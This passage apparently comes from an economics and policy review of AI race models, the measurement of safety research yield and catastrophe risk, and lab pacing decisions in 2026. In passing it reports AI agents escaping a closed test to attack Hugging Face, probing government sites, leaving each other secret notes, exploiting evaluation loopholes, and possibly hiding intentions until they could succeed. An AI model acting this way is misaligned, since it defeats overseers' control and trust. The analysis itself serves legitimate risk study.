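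Gan assumes a yield at which six extra weeks of safety research would remove about 11 percent of the remaining hazard. If the same progress took ten times as long, six weeks would remove about 1 percent. A lab might reasonably accept a delay if it believed the first figure but refuse the same delay if it believed the second.

Researchers could measure the yield of safety work on faults they create themselves. They might give test models a hidden goal and allow separate teams one, two, four or eight weeks to find and remove it. The results would show whether each additional week of work removes the same percentage of the remaining faults, which would help decide whether to spend a safety budget on one method or several.

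Success at removing planted faults may be weak evidence of success with faults that arise on their own, or with systems much more capable than the people studying them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test can show improvement where there is none.

Counting real incidents before and after a new safeguard avoids that problem but creates others. OpenAI announced new safeguards in August 2026 and disclosed more incidents in September, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that those incidents dated from the summer. Counting them by disclosure date could make the safeguards look ineffective. We cannot tell from such a count whether a method works unless we know when each incident happened and which safeguards were in place at the time.

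### What surveys say about catastrophe

Surveys can measure what people believe about the probability of catastrophe. The largest well-known one, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

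*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with a good record on short-term questions gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent among experts in the field. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups barely moved closer together.

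These numbers have well-known weaknesses. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded. Experts at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting, and people who forecast the next year well may not do as well forecasting to the end of the century. Both studies also came before the AI incidents of 2026.

A more serious problem for the models is that they need the risk under a particular policy, such as a race at full speed, but most survey questions ask for one overall probability. Suppose someone thinks an unrestrained race has a 30 percent chance of happening and would carry a 20 percent risk, while any other course would carry a 2 percent risk. That person's overall answer would be 7.4 percent. Using that figure as the risk of a race would understate the danger by almost two thirds.

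A better survey would ask the same people to estimate the risk under several specific policies, including a race, a 12-month delay and a much larger safety share. The differences between their answers would show what each respondent believes about the safety yield. Questions about smaller events in the next year or two would let researchers check whose answers deserve more weight.

### Learning from near misses

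Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because serious accidents are too rare to give a reliable estimate of risk. They would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from the accident record alone that a reactor's risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. So they also study events in which some safeguards failed and others held.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission later put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up such probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate:

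accident rate = sum over all types of near miss of (frequency × chance that the remaining safeguards fail)

For example, if 1,000 reactor-years produce ten near misses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the estimate is one accident per 100,000 reactor-years.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and others in aviation report mistakes. The reports are useful for finding causes, but NASA warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Many airlines also analyse recorded data from their flights, so they can count both how often something went wrong and how many flights took place.

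Published AI incident reports are much more like the pilots' reports. They describe serious events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that in the other cases labs disclosed around that time, the models already had internet access. These are different types of near miss, so an analyst should not simply add them together.

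Estimating how often such events happen would require a complete count and the number of model runs it covers. OpenAI says it used to monitor mainly the work it considered most dangerous, and Forlini reports that its agents left each other secret notes for months before the attack. Now that OpenAI monitors more of its models' activity, it will probably find more incidents even if the models behave no worse. Models also change every few months, so last year's incidents may not represent this year's risk.

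The second factor in the formula, the chance that a serious escape leads to catastrophe, is even less certain. Nuclear analysts know which pumps and valves stand between a fault and a melted core, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI takeover. For a lab with ten serious escapes a year, the estimated annual risk is about 1 percent if that chance is 1 in 1,000, and 0.01 percent if it is 1 in 100,000. An AI that hid its intentions until it could succeed might also produce no near misses.

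Near-miss methods could already help with narrower accidents, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another company's systems. Labs would have to report every event above an agreed threshold, the number of runs, and which safeguards failed and which held.

### What rivals do when one lab slows

OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face seems to offer a chance to observe how a rival responds. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and work on products continued. About two weeks after OpenAI gave these details, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

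This fits the idea that labs match each other's restraint, but Anthropic also had its own reasons. It was responding to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both companies had also endorsed their employees' call for pacing, and both may have wanted to look responsible before their share sales. OpenAI's motives were mixed too, since its safety policy committed it to pausing if a model reached the level of danger it suspected in Astra.

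The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret, because it gave rivals reasons both to hurry and to be careful. It signaled that Anthropic was ahead and that models of this kind were dangerous.

Anthropic's latest delay is a cleaner case. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing for investors a month earlier that it would not slow down much on its own. But on the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, so the two labs may have been responding to the same pressures. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also reports on a suit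 alleging that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, so a lab that slowed down in response to a rival would now have a reason not to admit it.

Outsiders are unlikely to see the response in capability scores, because the typical error in estimating the gap between two models is more than six weeks. They would need data on each lab's weekly research compute for several months before and after the announcement. Slowdowns that reveal nothing about danger, such as those caused by a late chip delivery or a data centre fire, would provide better evidence, because rivals who learn of the delay and change their own research compute are unlikely to be reacting to a newly discovered hazard. Laboratory games avoid these complications, but the people who play them may not behave as AI labs do. A convincing estimate may take years because there are few labs and few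 interruptions.

The table sorts what researchers could learn about each quantity by what they would need to learn it.

| Quantity | Measurable now | Measurable with disclosure | Matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | Share of published research | Share of money, staff and compute | Which work counts as safety |
| Lead between labs | Gap between released models, to within about four months | Gap between internal models | Which abilities matter most |
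| Contest sensitivity | Switching among OpenRouter's buyers | Switching by large companies and app users | Value of being first to far more capable AI |
| Cost of safety methods | Cost on open-weight models | Cost on labs' best models | Cost on future systems |
| Safety yield | Success at removing planted faults | Fall in known kinds of misbehaviour | Fall in the risk of catastrophe |
| Probability of catastrophe | What researchers and forecasters believe | Frequency of near misses | The probability itself |
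| Rivals' response to a slowdown | Announced pauses and delays | Changes in research compute | How rivals would act with more at stake |

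## What labs and governments took from these models

Labs and governments can borrow a model's reasoning without measuring anything in it, for example to argue that a lab achieves little by slowing down alone. The best evidence of this would be a decision document that cites a model. Weaker evidence would be that someone who built a model advised the decision-makers or went to work for them. A resemblance between their reasoning and a model's is weaker still, because people who have never read a formal model can see that competitors push each other to hurry.

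None of the passages quoted below cites any of these models. The table therefore shows whether a modeller is known to have taken part in each episode, and which model the quoted reasoning most resembles.

| Decision or argument | Modeller known to have taken part | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to stop competing, 2018 | None | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Safety commitments that depend on rivals, from 2023 | None | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
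| Aschenbrenner argues for a national lead, 2024 | Aschenbrenner himself | Tan, not his own growth model |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | None | Tan |
| Anthropic sets out conditions for a slowdown, June 2026 | None | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
| Lab employees call for pacing, July 2026 | Carlsmith, as a signatory | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | None | Carlsmith's safety range |

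Several modellers have worked at labs. Carlsmith is at Anthropic, Leopold Aschenbrenner was at OpenAI, and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote two of the race models, has worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind. Their colleagues may well have heard these ideas from them, but their employment alone doesn't show that a model influenced a particular decision.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later described the clause as part of an attempt to align its incentives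 with a good outcome.

A lab that kept this promise would reduce two causes of risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, published five years before OpenAI's Charter. It would leave the race with one fewer competitor, and it would show little enmity towards the winner. The promise also addresses the danger of the frustrated laggard, which deploys crude technology because it expects to lose. But OpenAI gave no source for the idea, and people worried about a race could easily have thought of it themselves.

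The promise is hard to apply. OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious, and the trigger applies to only one project at a time. If three rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one would succeed, but none would meet the trigger.

It is also unclear whether the promise still holds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left it out of a new list in April, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. In the new list, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That commitment is weaker because it has no trigger and lets OpenAI keep competing.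 Rivals also have some reason to doubt OpenAI's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that OpenAI broke its 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of its compute to aligning superintelligent AI.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to introduce stricter safeguards once its models passed certain levels of capability. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

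Such a clause makes sense if a rival's carelessness makes a lab's own safeguards pointless, as in Tan's race, where only the first AI to be deployed matters. It is harder to justify if each lab's systems add to the danger, as in Gan's model. Suppose a rival's systems carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the lab's own systems would carry the same risk without safeguards and no risk with them. If the two risks are independent, dropping the safeguards raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent.

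The clause might also discourage rivals from cutting corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs keep to a slower pace because they know that speeding up would start a race. This deterrent works only if labs can see what their rivals are doing.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added commitments that work in the opposite direction. It will aim to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Anthropic kept an appendix on these commitments in the July version. Such promises could help labs settle on restraint when both racing and pacing are equilibria. But two labs that each promise to be careful once the other is careful may both keep waiting, like the firms in *Racing to Ruin* that want proof that their rival has stopped.

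### From growth theory to a national lead

Aschenbrenner wrote the 2019 draft of the growth model that he and Philip Trammell later developed together. In 2024 he published a long prediction about the next decade of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a passage in which he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and asked whether it could keep its lead over authoritarian powers. They add that the prediction has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles", but a government document that relied on it would be stronger evidence of influence.

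The growth model has only one planner and no rival country, and its case for speed doesn't cover accelerating AI ahead of safety work. So even if the model was influential, it didn't persuade anyone to race. The argument for a national lead depends on two further premises, that AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else and that a rival's victory would be a disaster. Aschenbrenner's argument appealed to the fear of conquest that Carl Shulman had raised as an objection to the 2019 draft.

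Other race arguments also reached Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and that the government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. RAND published a formal model for policymakers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but its publication doesn't show that policymakers used it. Companies reached policymakers more directly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the biggest technology firms promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

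### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

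Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from acting together but nobody can achieve much alone. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

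Anthropic's argument is race reasoning, which not all the models support. In Gan's example, one lab that slows down alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, mostly because its own systems become less dangerous. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the lab that pauses gives up some protective influence. Tan's saviour premium describes one such case, in which a state that steps back raises the risk because its own AI would have been safer than its rival's. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much safer its work is than its competitors' and on how much its research helps everyone, and the existence of a race doesn't establish either.

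Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, and a RAND report on protecting model weights described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

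A lab could want to keep a promise to pause and still not know when its systems have reached the threshold for pausing. This problem is almost absent from the race models, where labs usually know exactly how dangerous their systems are.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider labs' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In the minimal race, a lab gains by committing to go slower only if its rival believes the commitment, and rivals that have seen one promise revised will be less willing to believe the next.

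### Conditions, a letter and two essays

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI that helps to build its successors. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a lab that carried on could inherit the lead.

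*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains the same problem, since hidden progress makes breaking the pace more attractive. But Anthropic compared the problem to arms control instead, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that nuclear verification took decades to build. Goldstein, who considers China the greatest obstacle to any pause, objects that Anthropic never mentioned it in this part of its analysis.

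In July, employees of the leading labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. A copy of the list of signatories had 1,134 entries on 28 July, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

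Carlsmith also signed the letter, which is the clearest link between a modeller and any of the 2026 statements, but one signature among more than a thousand doesn't show that his ideas shaped the text. The phrase "classic prisoner's dilemma" was Axios's own description of the situation. The letter is good evidence that many employees feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that they would accept the consequences of a slowdown, because signing required little sacrifice.

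Amodei explained his September essay by citing two events that had convinced him: AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His aim of letting risk prevention keep up with capabilities is very close to Carlsmith's advice to keep the capability frontier inside the safety range. He proposed three steps, sorted by who could take them. Anthropic would act on its own to give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries and their companies would coordinate limits on speed, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states.

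Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, by contrast, researchers learn as much per month from weak systems as from strong ones. If Amodei is right, labs should save most of their delay for later, but labs in Gan's model can't do this because each keeps the same research share throughout.

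*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The speed limits most closely match the common rules in the race models.

### Models that followed the news

By 2026 labs were also influencing modellers. Gan applied his model to the White House Accord after the companies signed it, and took his main numbers from a policy proposal published in August. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the employees' statement on pacing. Tan uses public remarks by the heads of three labs as evidence of the saviour premium.

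Economists should pay attention to what labs do, but this makes a resemblance between a model's conclusions and a lab's views even weaker evidence that the model influenced the lab. If a lab leader recommends pacing and a new model supports it, the modeller may have got the idea from the lab. In that case, a government that treated the two as independent support for pacing would count the same argument twice.

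### When a race is not what it seems

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace argues that people confuse racing with being in a race. She imagines champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, many labs may be building AI quickly even though speed is bad for them. She compares them to cities that each rush to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

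The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. It also exposes a weakness in Gan's calibration, where Gan assumes that labs at full speed are pursuing their own interests and infers from this how strongly the contest must reward a lead. If the labs are mistaken about their interests, their speed is weak evidence of what winning is worth, and better information might slow them down even if the prize stayed the same.

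Talk of a race can also help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the race narrative as a risk in addition to those of an actual race, such as cutting corners. Carlsmith's stag hunt shows how the narrative could do harm. If rushing guarantees that you win, it lowers the risk of extinction in that example only when you think your rival is more than 80 percent likely to rush. A speech that raises your estimate from 70 to 90 percent changes your best choice, even if your rival's plans haven't changed.

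Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the case for racing fails even for someone who cares only about national interest. They start with the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Solving alignment would not keep a country from going to war to stop a rival's project, or keep whoever controls AI from misusing it. Laws and treaties might, but they take time. Racing also undermines safety research, because a test that reveals danger is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

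The revised model lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better than one that holds back if its rival races. The case against racing therefore also requires that racing make a rival more likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1, and holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. With the original payoffs, the cutoff would be one third.

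Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers and expect cooperation to bring benefits that the table leaves out. Their argument is strongest where a country's restraint is visible and its rival is undecided. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries.

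### Fear of authoritarian rivals

Governments and lab leaders often reply that losing to an authoritarian state would be intolerable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei also rejects a halt, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he thinks democracies can slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes him as believing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

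The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues can show how much the fear of a rival's victory matters. In their first example, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to a state. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both are sure to pause only if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. If a rival's safe victory is instead as bad as one's own is good (W = 2), these thresholds rise to 4.2 and 18.7.

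Fear of a rival is therefore a coherent reason to run more risk, but not unlimited risk. Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as a safe win is good should still prefer to pause in this example. Bessent's remark, taken literally, rules out that comparison. The example also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, so a government that doubts this has a better reason to continue than fear of China alone.

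### A race to the top

Amodei's second reply is that competition can also improve safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the race to the top and says it works best for the leading company.

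Most of the race models leave this force out because they treat safety purely as a cost. In the extended minimal race, this force would raise c, the competitive performance gained per unit of safety spending, and even a modest increase in c would greatly lower the risk. The published evidence that c is large comes mainly from Anthropic. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks.

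That is reasonable evidence that labs copy visible, fairly cheap practices. Anthropic said it had introduced its current level of safeguards at reasonable cost. It is not evidence that the same force can make labs slow down, and the February change suggests that it was too weak to sustain even Anthropic's own promise to pause. Some startup customers also disliked the labs' later pledges to slow down.

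Mowshowitz also objects that a lab that leads in order to raise other labs' safety standards pushes them to build superintelligence sooner, a tension Amodei acknowledges. He adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its safety practices influenced them. A lab could test this by having an outside researcher anonymously survey people who declined its job offers.

Employees can also reward caution by leaving labs that race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who signed the July letter, left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Labs would lose more by racing if many researchers did the same, but if only the most worried left, the remaining staff might favour speed more than before.

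### Who gains from restraint

Coxon also accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving AI. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

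A lab can honestly ask for restraint while it races, because in the minimal race both labs would be better off under a speed limit, yet neither gains by slowing down alone. This defence is less convincing for a lab that is ahead. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up loses only about 1.5 percent if the rival then keeps racing. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks is some evidence that it accepts this, although the delay is short.

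Another charge is that calls for restraint protect the companies that make them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require its competitors to do testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

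A rule can protect established companies and still reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model even implies that fewer competitors would help. Anthropic has also written that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But a company that writes the rules can choose the risk-reducing ones that hurt its rivals most. Its intentions are easier to judge from its lobbying than from its essays. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned of the dangers.

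Karpf's most practical objection is that the embedded evaluators may not be independent, either because they earn far less than the lab staff beside them and hope for a job there, or because the lab's funders pay them well. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. A government could address much of this objection by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, requiring every frontier lab to admit them, and barring them from working for a lab for some years afterwards.
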